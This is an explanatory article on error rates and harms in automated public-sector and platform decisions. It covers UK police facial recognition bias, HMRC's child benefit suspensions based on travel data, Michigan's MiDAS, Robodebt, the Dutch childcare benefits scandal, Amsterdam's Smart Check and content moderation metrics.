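Errors in identification are harder to count than errors that send a family home without grain. The family knows that something has gone wrong, but a person whom police software wrongly suggests as a suspect may never find out.

British police use retrospective facial recognition to identify people in images from CCTV, phones, doorbells and social media. The software compares each image with the more than 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database, gives every photo a similarity score and returns the highest-scoring ones. According to the government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, a trained operator then looks at the results. If the operator confirms a match, it goes to an investigating officer, who reviews it again along with the other evidence.

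Police forces made 291,341 retrospective facial recognition searches in the year to March 31, 2026, and 74% of them, roughly 216,000, returned at least one possible match. The figures do not show how many of those searches found the right person. They come from the police inspectorate for England and Wales, as reported in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software.

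Evidence from Scotland suggests the number may be much lower. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found evidence of 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches, or about 2%. Of those, 57 came from the Police National Database and the rest from a separate database of child abuse images. The 2% figure is not a measure of accuracy, because a force that kept poor records of its successes would also produce a low figure. But it is far below 74%, and it counts results that helped someone, which the 74% figure does not.

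### What the National Physical Laboratory found

The Home Office commissioned a test of the database's algorithm, which the company Cognitec made. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, ran the test and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used photos of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras but also some teenage police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photos. The custody photos showed equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and white people.

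In 3,513 of the searches, the database contained a photo of the volunteer, and the algorithm ranked that photo first in 3,510 of them. A police force could fairly call this 99.9% accuracy, but that figure applies only when the right person is in the database.

Another 3,914 searches were therefore for volunteers whose photos were not in the database. The correct result of these searches is an empty list, which the algorithm can produce only if the police set a threshold.

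| Threshold | False positive rate, everyone | False positive rate, white people | False positive rate, Black women | True matches missed, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 11.6% | 71.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 2.4% | 38.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 0.04% | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.1% |

At a threshold of 0.8, an average of 2.7% of searches returned a false match, but the rate varied widely between groups. Hardly any searches for white people returned a false match, while about one in ten searches for Black women did. The rate for Black men was 0.4%, so results by ethnicity alone would have hidden the difference between Black women and Black men. Age also mattered, with a rate of 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

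Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false match, but the algorithm then missed 8.1% of the people in the database. The misses were also unequal, occurring in 17% of searches for Black men and 1% of searches for Asian men. A missed match may leave a victim's case unsolved, though it does not hurt the person police are looking for.

Between those settings, 0.85 looks like a good compromise. Compared with 0.8, it cut false positives by more than 90% but missed another 1.6% of true matches. Black women still had the highest false positive rate, but it fell from 9.9% to 1.2%.

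### How far the test applies to real searches

These rates come from a fairly small number of people. The test included 60 Black women, and given the laboratory's margin of error, their true rate at a threshold of 0.8 could be anywhere between about 5% and 15%. The 0.04% rate for white people is so low that a single volunteer could account for it. The measured rate for Black women is about 250 times as high. The gap is large and very unlikely to be due to chance, but this test is too small to show whether the true ratio is 50 or 500.

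The absence of false matches at 0.9 is uncertain for the same reason. By the rule of three, no false matches in 3,914 independent searches would mean a true rate of at most 0.08%. But the searches used several photos of each volunteer. If a volunteer's chance resemblance to someone else persists across photos, the test has only 401 independent results, one per volunteer, and the limit rises to about 0.7% overall and about 5% for the 60 Black women.

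A larger problem is that the real database has more than 100 times as many photos as the test, so each search has many more chances of a false match. If false matches were spread evenly, a rate of 0.2% against 180,000 photos would become about 19% against 19 million. If half of the year's 291,341 searches were for people with no custody photo, about 290 searches would return a false match at 0.2%, and about 28,000 would at 19%. The real increase is probably smaller, because false matches concentrate on certain faces, which already produce them in the small database. Even so, police should not use the laboratory's rates to predict the results of their own searches.

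The volunteers' photos were also sharp, well framed and mostly taken from the front, whereas police often have a blurred still from a camera mounted near the ceiling. With images like that, the algorithm would miss more true matches at any threshold.

### Whose faces the police search for

A false match in a retrospective search can make someone in the database a suspect in a crime committed by a stranger, but it does no direct harm to the person in the CCTV image. Most of the wrong candidates have the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the image, so a group's risk depends partly on how often the police search for people who look like its members.

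The laboratory examined this by recalculating its results for different mixes of searches. The next table uses a threshold of 0.7 and compares an equal number of searches for each group with a mix proportional to each group's police arrests. Each group's share of arrests is calculated from the arrest numbers the laboratory used.

| Group | Share of false top matches if police search equally for every group | Share of arrests | Share of false top matches if searches follow arrests |
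|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 20% | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 19% | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 37% | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 12% | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 8% | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 4% | 69% | 29% |

When demographic groups are searched equally often, 34% of searches for people who are not in the database return a false match, and Black women make up 37% of the top candidates, so about 126 Black women are wrongly listed first for every 1,000 such searches. When searches are distributed in proportion to arrests, only 13% return a false match and Black women make up 9% of the top candidates, or about 12 per 1,000 searches. The laboratory concludes that whose images the police search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does.

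That is true of the number of Black women affected, but the algorithm's bias still matters. In the arrest-based mix, white men are the subject of 69% of searches but only 29% of false top matches, while Asian men are the subject of 7% of searches and 27% of false top matches. With an unbiased algorithm and the same database, each group's share of false top matches would have been much closer to its share of searches.

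The test database also held equal numbers of each group. A real database that reflected arrests would contain far more white men and far fewer Black women, so the software would have more opportunities to confuse white men with one another. The laboratory's shares are therefore examples, not estimates of who is being wrongly listed today. To estimate that, the police would have to record the ethnicity, sex and age of the people they search for and of the candidates the software returns.

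### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

A review by the National Physical Laboratory found that a facial recognition system used by UK police was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. Police chiefs learned about this bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policing across the UK, then ordered forces to use a higher threshold for matches, according to council documents described by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

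It reversed the order the next month. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to the council's documents, the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

The share of searches that return a possible match is a poor measure of effectiveness, because wrong matches raise it too. A force could raise it to 100% by setting no threshold. The council needed to know how many correct identifications it had lost, and the fall from 56% to 14% does not measure that.

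In the laboratory's later test, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 lost about 8% of true matches. In the field, the same change cut the number of searches that returned a possible match by three-quarters. If the real images behaved like the test images, nearly all of the lost results were wrong, and officers were better off without them. If most of the lost results were correct, real images score far lower than the test images did, and the laboratory's figures greatly understate how many people the software misses. The truth may lie between the two. The council could have found out by checking how the investigations ended for a sample of the searches that lost their matches.

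Fussey, who used to review the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the decision made him wonder whether police find the technology useful only when they put up with its race and gender bias. In their defence, the police could argue that an extra candidate matters little if a trained person rejects it in a minute, while a missed one may be a violent offender. That argument holds only if people reliably reject the wrong candidates.

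In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney wrote that the regulator had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use. In the year to March 2026, 74% of searches returned a possible match, which suggests that the threshold is not strict, although that figure may include searches of other databases.

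### From a possible match to an arrest

According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database as of November 2025. The APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners in England and Wales, agreed that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but described this as "more by luck than design".

In January 2026, police wrongly arrested an Asian man, Alvi Choudhury. Russell Webster, who writes about drugs and crime policy, reports that retrospective facial recognition was implicated in the arrest. If a false match did lead officers to Choudhury, both the trained operator and the investigating officer had failed to catch it. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens, but it shows why the earlier absence of reports was weak evidence of safety, since a force can report only the mistakes it recognises and traces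 to a search.

The inspectorate examined those human checks in a report published in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, quotes several of the report's findings. Some investigators treated a match as evidence, not knowing that it was only intelligence they had to corroborate before acting. Some did not always make enough further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

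Matches were also less reliable because users had uploaded blurred images and images with several faces. Forces had also kept custody photos that they should have deleted by law. Only people in the database can be falsely matched, so keeping these photos exposed people to a risk that deletion would have removed. CaraComp adds that forces did not always record their searches, so someone could become a suspect with no record of why.

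These findings matter more than the usual concern about careless reviewers because the software chooses candidates for their resemblance to the face in the image. It searches 19 million photos, whereas a witness who picks out a lookalike chooses from the few people nearby, so even a wrong candidate may look very convincing. An operator and an investigating officer who compare the same two pictures can easily make the same mistake. Phone records or an alibi would be a much better second check because they don't depend on what the suspect looks like.

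The Home Office maintains that the safeguards work. In December 2025 it told Wilding and Boffey that people were involved at every step and that police took no further action without trained officers "carefully reviewing results". Its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* reports that the police had reissued their training and guidance, and that the department had asked the inspectorate to look into the matter. The department deserves credit for requesting the inspection, which then contradicted part of its reassurance. When the inspectors published their report, Ben Russell, the police chiefs' lead on facial recognition, welcomed their recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities" and said policing remained committed to using it responsibly.

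The Home Office has also bought a replacement algorithm, which it describes as having "no statistically significant bias". That is less reassuring if the test was small. When the laboratory tested the present algorithm at a threshold of 0.85, 1.2% of searches for Black women returned a false match and none of those for white people did, but it considered the differences between groups too small to be statistically significant. A larger test might have found that gap significant. On November 4, 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new legislation and an independent watchdog.

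Live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, has been much more precise. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of 2,077 Metropolitan Police alerts were correct. In Western Australia, police scanned 1,380,882 faces during a five-month trial and reported nine incorrect alerts, though Bot Mutiny notes that Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated the error rate. Nine is a tiny share of the scans, but precision can't be calculated without the total number of alerts.

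An error in a live search can still be unpleasant. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime in London, is suing the Metropolitan Police after its cameras wrongly identified him. Police did not arrest him, but he says they detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. He could at least show them his identity documents on the spot. If a retrospective search wrongly connects someone with a burglary from weeks earlier, they may have to prove where they were that night, and they may not remember.

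## What happened when benefit decisions were automated?

In autumn 2025, thousands of British parents also had to prove where they had been, in their case to keep their child benefit. The UK's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays the benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents can claim for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so payments may continue for years after a family moves abroad. HMRC put the cost of fraud and error in child benefit at £270 million in 2024–25, or 2.0% of spending on the benefit, and claimants who had left the country were one of the main causes.

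HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, which compared them with airline passenger data and returned the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. This was data matching, not machine learning, and HMRC staff made each decision to suspend payments. The fullest account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

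HMRC knew that the travel data could not show where anyone lived. Airlines supply passenger details before departure, so the data include people who never boarded. *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted*, an article from the Belfast news site The Detail, describes a woman who lost her payments after cancelling a trip to Norway, and another who missed her flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis. Tina Pearson, a single parent in Yorkshire without a passport, received a letter claiming that she had moved to Spain. She thought it was a scam and ignored it until her payments stopped.

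### The pilot and the rollout

HMRC tried the method between March and December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Experienced staff looked for each matched person in payroll records and took no action if the person still had a job in Britain. This check removed 12% of the matches, and other checks removed another 2%. HMRC immediately suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 families and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

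The process HMRC launched in August 2025 used temporary workers instead of the experienced staff, who were not yet available. HMRC thought the payroll check was too complicated for the temporary workers, so it moved the check to the end of the enquiry. For travel to most European countries, it also replaced a much shorter form with a 14-page one containing 73 questions. The Home Office searched five years of travel data instead of one. HMRC had not planned this and did not notice until after the launch, because about the same share of claimants matched as before.

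Operational staff agreed the changes to the payroll check and the form at a workshop in May 2025, and no senior official was responsible for approving them. An internal assessment described the risk of wrongly stopping payments as "remote" and "tolerable", according to The Detail's *Around 90% of NI parents were wrongly targeted*.

| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | 2025 rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
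| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by a payroll check | 527 (13%), before any suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Eligible families whose payments HMRC suspended | 1,411 | 14,156 |

The National Audit Office said in its press summary that HMRC suspended payments to "over 8000" eligible claimants. That number appears to leave out the 5,327 families whom the payroll check cleared, although they had lost their payments too.

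Restoring the check would have solved only part of the problem. Without those 5,327 families, HMRC would have suspended 18,467 payments, of which 49% went to people it later confirmed as ineligible, compared with 61% in the pilot. The check also protects people who are self-employed or have no job much less well, because payroll records do not cover them. In the pilot, it cleared only 527 (27%) of the 1,938 matched families who were still eligible.

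HMRC says the share of ineligible claims was lower in the rollout mainly because, once complaints began, it let people confirm over the phone that they lived in the UK. The National Audit Office agrees that this probably lowered the standard of evidence, so some of the families counted as eligible may not have been. HMRC also ended payments to people who never replied, and in January 2026 it told MPs that about 5,600 such people were deemed to have left the country, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). Failing to reply is reasonable evidence that someone has moved, but Pearson didn't reply at first either, so some of these people may still have been eligible.

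### Wrong about most flags and right about most families

HMRC's chief executive gave newer figures in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). By July 27, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of the families as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible, with about 100 cases still open. HMRC had therefore suspended benefits for roughly three eligible families for every two ineligible ones.

The 14,400 families whose payments were wrongly suspended are 0.2% of the 6.9 million who receive child benefit, so HMRC could truthfully have reported that it had not wrongly suspended 99.8% of families. Both error rates are correct, but the 61% is a share of suspensions, while the 0.2% is a share of all families receiving the benefit, including millions whose travel nobody examined.

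It is fairer to measure the error rate against only the families HMRC actually checked. HMRC has not published that number, but the pilot allows an estimate. The Home Office matched 4,262 of the 200,000 people in the pilot, or 2.1%, and 40,537 people for the rollout. HMRC says the match rate was roughly the same in both, which would mean the rollout screened about 1.9 million claimants. HMRC postponed about 38% of the cases that remained after its initial checks, so the suspensions came from the equivalent of about 1.2 million families. On this estimate, HMRC wrongly suspended about 1.2% of the families it checked, six times the share for all families. At the same rate, checking all 6.9 million families would have led to about 84,000 wrongful suspensions.

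The 99.8% figure also leaves out the ineligible families that HMRC missed. In the pilot's random sample, 1.1% of people were ineligible, which would mean about 77,000 nationally. The rollout found 9,300 of them. Counting the other 68,000 or so as mistakes lowers HMRC's accuracy across all families to 98.8%. If HMRC had suspended nobody, its accuracy would have been 98.9%. Any check that produces more wrong flags than right ones makes overall accuracy worse than doing nothing. Such a check can still be worth running if a wrong flag does little harm, so the value of this one depended on what HMRC did to the families it flagged.

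### Northern Ireland

Some families in Northern Ireland fly out of Belfast and come home through Dublin Airport, in the Republic of Ireland, because flights there are often cheaper or more convenient. They then cross a land border with no passport checks. The Home Office had a record of their departure but not of their return, so they appeared to have emigrated. The same route would cause the same error on their next holiday. Other families had returned through Belfast, but their return was missing from the Home Office's incomplete data.

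According to Marks, 744 of the 826 families investigated in Northern Ireland were eligible, so 90% of the suspensions there were wrong. HMRC had originally undercounted these families. In January 2026, Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026) gave their number as 346 in *Child Benefit*, a written answer to Parliament.

Parents flagged in Northern Ireland were much more likely to be innocent than those flagged elsewhere, but this barely affected the UK average because Northern Ireland accounted for just 3.5% of the enquiries. Leaving it out lowers the share of wrong suspensions from about 61% to 59%. Only about 5% of the wrongly suspended families lived there.

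The problem had already appeared in the pilot, though reports differ on the error rate. The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate* reports that the travel data flagged 129 families in Northern Ireland, of whom only 28 had left, an error rate of 78%. GB News' *‘We’re very sorry’: HMRC admits error as families wrongly lose child benefit* gives 72%. The lower figure most likely excludes families whom payroll checks cleared. If the checks had cleared 29 families, 72 of the remaining 100 would have been eligible.

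The pilot included enough cases from Northern Ireland to show that something was different there, if anyone had calculated its error rate separately. Across the UK, 46% of the pilot's investigated matches were wrong. At that rate, about 60 of the 129 matches from Northern Ireland should have been wrong, give or take 11, but 101 were. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told MPs that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, which may have been too few to reveal the problem. Advice NI, a charity that HMRC funds to help people with benefits, told The Detail that it could have warned HMRC about the risk if HMRC had mentioned the plan.

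### Why the reported error rate kept changing

While the investigation was under way, newspapers and politicians quoted very different error rates for the same 23,794 cases. In November 2025, HMRC disclosed in a letter that 3,673 families had been confirmed as eligible by the end of October. Weeks later the government raised the number to 14,994, or 63%, and an MP concluded that only 4.3% had been claiming incorrectly. At the end of December, HMRC put reinstated payments at 71%. HMRC later corrected its data, and Marks gives this revised history.

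| End of month | Confirmed eligible | Ineligible | Still open | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 19% |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
| July 2026 (to the 27th) | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

Eligible families had a strong incentive to answer quickly, and HMRC could clear many of them from payroll records. People who had moved abroad often didn't answer, so HMRC closed their cases last. Anyone who treated the closed cases as typical in December would have concluded that 92% of the suspensions were wrong. HMRC instead overestimated how many people were ineligible, because it relied on its pilot. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* quotes an internal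 report in which HMRC still expected about 64% of cases to be ineligible. The final share will be close to 39%, although it has already fallen slightly as people have successfully challenged decisions.

HMRC could not tell the auditors how long eligible families went without money on average, but its monthly counts allow a rough estimate. Of the 14,400 families eventually confirmed as eligible, 11,900 were still waiting at the end of October, 3,600 at the end of November and 1,600 at the end of December. With an allowance for August and September, this adds up to about 25,000 family-months, or an average of roughly seven weeks per family. At the 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives about £45 a week, so it would have been about £315 short after seven weeks. HMRC then paid the arrears.

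### HMRC's defence and the 2026 changes

HMRC's main defence is that the alternatives are worse. It contacts fewer than 2% of claimants, but without travel data it might have to ask all of them to keep confirming that they live in the UK. In the pilot, 61% of the families whose payments it suspended were ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other child benefit enquiries. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025), which summarises a letter from Marks, reports that HMRC also stresses that no automated system ends anyone's entitlement. HMRC estimates that the 2025 rollout saved £60 million, and originally expected the whole programme to save £366 million over five years, or about £14 for every £1 spent.

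This is a good argument for using travel data to decide whom to ask, but a poor one for stopping the money before asking. HMRC's internal report justified immediate suspension partly as a way of "prompting customers to contact us", but a letter or phone call could have prompted many of them with much less harm to eligible families.

Waiting a month would also have cost HMRC little. If each of the 9,300 ineligible families had two children, HMRC would have paid out about £1.8 million more, or 3% of the estimated saving, and could have tried to recover it. A month's notice would have let many of the 14,400 eligible families keep their payments without interruption. The human decision-makers did not protect families in this way, because they suspended payments based on data that everyone involved knew was incomplete.

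The £60 million excludes the cost of running the checks and correcting the mistakes. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls from the affected families. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, about £63 each. HMRC regards the small total as a sign that few people suffered. But families had to ask for compensation and show financial loss or distress, so the total is a poor measure of how many went into debt or spent days collecting bank statements.

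When HMRC restarted the programme in March 2026, it gave families at least a month to reply before suspending their payments, and another month before deciding whether to end them. Staff check payroll records before contacting anyone. The Home Office added ferry and rail journeys to its data, and HMRC excluded Northern Irish claimants who had travelled to Ireland. The new form has 15 to 18 questions, and people can skip those that do not apply. HMRC started by opening only 50 cases a week and had opened almost 4,100 by July 27.

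Marks reports that almost half of the about 650 cases closed by then were ineligible, compared with 39% in the earlier rollout, and takes this as evidence that the changes have worked. It is too early to tell, because five-sixths of the new cases were still open and the early results last time predicted the final ones very poorly. He now expects the programme to save less than the government had forecast. To make up some of the shortfall, HMRC has proposed searching a longer period of travel data, this time with checks to exclude absences from before the family claimed.

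### How MiDAS inferred fraud

HMRC at least asked people for evidence before deciding they were ineligible. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) accused people of fraud without any human involvement. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced it in October 2013, after the recession had left the agency $3.8 billion in debt to the federal government. Carr explains in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that state auditors had also criticised the agency for missing overpayments and failing to collect fraud penalties.

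MiDAS applied fixed rules. It compared what claimants had reported with information from employers and other sources, and treated a discrepancy as possible fraud. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week, so the system sometimes spread a quarter's wages evenly over 13 weeks. If a man earned $3,900 in January, lost his job at the end of the month and claimed benefits in February and March, this method would show him earning $300 a week throughout the quarter, and he would appear to have hidden a job while claiming.

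The system then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, including a question about whether he had intentionally given false information. The questionnaire often went to an online account that people had stopped using once they found work. If he did not reply within ten days, or gave an answer that the rules did not accept, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud. The system therefore treated a mismatch as proof that someone had been overpaid, and an overpayment as proof that the person had lied, although neither was enough evidence.

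Kohl, a lawyer who represented some of the claimants, explains in *Automated Stategraft* that the agency demanded the benefits back with interest and a 400% penalty, the highest in the country. One of her clients, a disabled veteran, had received $8,946 and faced a bill of more than $50,000. The agency took money from claimants' wages and tax refunds, and some people went bankrupt or lost their homes. The agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year.

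### 93%, 85% and 8%

Most accounts of MiDAS give its error rate as 93%. Kohl writes that the system made over 60,000 fraud findings with that error rate, and that it wrongly accused 40,000 people. These figures cannot all describe the same cases, since 93% of 60,000 is nearly 56,000.

The 93% figure comes from the agency's early review of 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone. The agency reversed 20,965 of them. It later completed a larger review, and Robert Charette's *IEEE Spectrum* article *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018) reports the results separately for cases with and without human involvement.

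| Cases reviewed | Number of fraud findings | Share that were wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early review, computer alone | 22,427 | 93% | 21,000 |
| Full review, computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Full review, some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Full review, all cases | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The last row, calculated from the two above it, shows how a system with over 60,000 findings could wrongly accuse somewhat more than 40,000 people. A better figure than 93% is 70% for the whole system and 85% for the automated decisions alone. The 85% figure covers nearly twice as many cases as the 93% figure.

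Cases involving staff had about half the error rate of the others. Human involvement probably helped, although staff may also have handled a different kind of case. Even with staff involved, 44% of fraud findings were wrong, which is indefensible when the penalty is 400%.

The 8% figure is the share of fraud findings that were upheld when claimants appealed. The other 92% failed, but this does not confirm the 93% figure, because the people who appealed were not a random sample. Those who had lied had less reason to appeal, which would make the findings look less accurate than they were. Many innocent people could not appeal at all. The agency sent some decisions to addresses that were years out of date, and treated a finding as final after 30 days even if the claimant had never received it.

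These percentages are all shares of fraud findings, not false positive rates. A reversed finding doesn't always mean the person owed nothing, because someone can be overpaid through an honest mistake.

The agency stopped the automated findings in August 2015. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, on top of earlier refunds. The settlement averaged roughly $6,700 per person before legal costs and covered less than a tenth of those wrongly accused. When Kohl wrote, the agency was still collecting some of the debts that people had not challenged within 30 days.

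### Robodebt's averaging rule

Australia used a similar shortcut on a much larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, the scheme now known as Robodebt compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person could not explain the difference, the system divided the annual income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

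Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, reporting everything correctly. Her annual income would be A$13,000, so the rule would assign her A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar she earned above A$150 a fortnight, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$175 a fortnight, or A$2,275 in total, even though she owed nothing.

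The arithmetic in the averaging was correct, and running it again would have produced the same debt. The method could be right for someone with a steady income, but it was systematically wrong for people with casual or seasonal work, who are also especially likely to need benefits between jobs. To prove they did not owe the money, they had to find payslips that were sometimes several years old. A better computer would not have helped, because an annual total does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

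When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them. Some of these people had been overpaid and did owe money, but the government could not establish how much by averaging. In 2023 a royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

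The government had already agreed to refund the money it had collected, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay the victims another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. That would average about A$1,100 each for 433,000 people, though each payment depends on the person's circumstances.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

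A machine-learning model was one of several causes of a childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands. The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used the model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that staff were not told why an application had scored highly, so they had little to guide their review.

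The recovery rules made any mistake far more damaging. For years, the tax authority interpreted the law to mean that a parent who could not account for a small part of the cost had no right to any of the allowance. A mother who had received €10,000 but could not prove that she had paid €300 of her own share might have to return all of it. Under a proportionate rule, she would have owed a small fraction of that, even if the same model had flagged her application.

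The model did not cause all of the harm, some of which began before it was introduced. Investigators also suspected some childcare agencies of fraud and stopped the allowances of all the parents who used them, without establishing whether each parent had done anything wrong. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 also blamed ministers, civil servants, lawmakers and judges, and the government resigned the following month. Removing citizenship from the model would have made it fairer, but parents would still have faced ruin over small gaps in their paperwork.

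By 2025, nearly 70,000 parents had applied to be recognised as victims, and the government had accepted more than 40,000 of them. Each recognised parent is entitled to at least €30,000, for a total of at least €1.2 billion before any payments for greater losses. The model's error rate can't be calculated from either count, because the government compensates parents for how it treated them, whether or not the model flagged their cases.

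### Amsterdam's Smart Check

With this scandal in mind, Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system for checking welfare applications. The system, Smart Check, was a machine-learning model that chose which applications caseworkers should investigate further. Guo, Geiger and Braun describe it in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation for MIT Technology Review with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

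The city trained the model on about 3,400 earlier investigations. The model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. People can trace this type of model's scores back to each input, unlike those of the Dutch tax authority's model.

When the city tested the model on past cases, the model wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, even though nationality had been left out. Other inputs can be related to nationality, and the model had learned from investigations that caseworkers had chosen to open. The developers gave some training cases more weight and others less until the difference had largely disappeared.

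In a 2023 pilot, the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 new applications alongside its usual process. It compared how often the model and caseworkers were right, and checked whether the model's wrong flags fell evenly on different groups. The old bias had not returned, but the model now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding applications that needed investigating.

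The correction had worked on past cases but did not work on new applicants, possibly because they differed from the people in the training data, who had all been under investigation. The pilot was also too small to measure the gaps between groups precisely. The lack of improvement over caseworkers was a stronger reason to stop, since the city had little to gain by accepting even a small risk of bias.

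Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check in November 2023 after spending about €500,000 on it. A council representing welfare recipients had opposed the project from the start, arguing that the city should not treat applicants as suspects. The city found the problems before it relied on the model, and it spent far less than the billions the national government has spent on the childcare affair. But caseworkers then went back to choosing whom to investigate, and their past choices were one source of the bias the developers had found.

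## What happens when posts and accounts are judged automatically?

Amsterdam could give the work back to its caseworkers because it had a manageable number of applications, but social media companies have far too many posts to check by hand. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That was about 0.5% of all uploads, which implies some 35 billion uploads in three months. Social Media Today (2026) reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review.

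### From upload to appeal

A platform can check a new post in two ways. Hash matching turns a picture or video into a short code (a hash) and compares it with a database of hashes from files that people have already judged to break the rules. A classifier, a type of machine-learning model, scores how likely the post is to break a rule.

Suppose a network removes any post that scores above 95 and sends posts scoring between 70 and 95 to human moderators. It leaves the rest up unless a user reports them. People whose posts it removes can appeal, and a moderator or another automated system decides whether to restore the posts. If the moderators fall behind, the network can shorten their queue by raising the lower threshold from 70 to 80, which leaves more harmful posts up. It can also lower the upper threshold from 95 to 90, which removes more harmless posts before anybody has looked at them.

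In content moderation, a false positive is the removal of a post that the rules allow, and a false negative is a harmful post that stays up. The rules are mostly the companies' own. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their terms and conditions, not the law. Companies' error rates measure how well they apply those terms, so a removal that counts as correct may still take down lawful speech.

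### What prevalence leaves out

For years, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, featured prevalence most in its reports. Prevalence is the share of all views that go to content that breaks the rules, so it measures only the harmful posts that stay up. Suppose posts on a network receive a million views, of which 1,000 are views of harmful posts, a prevalence of 0.10%. The network then lowers its removal threshold, which removes harmful posts that would have received 500 views and harmless posts that would have received 20,000. Prevalence falls to about 0.05%, but it doesn't show how many harmless posts were removed.

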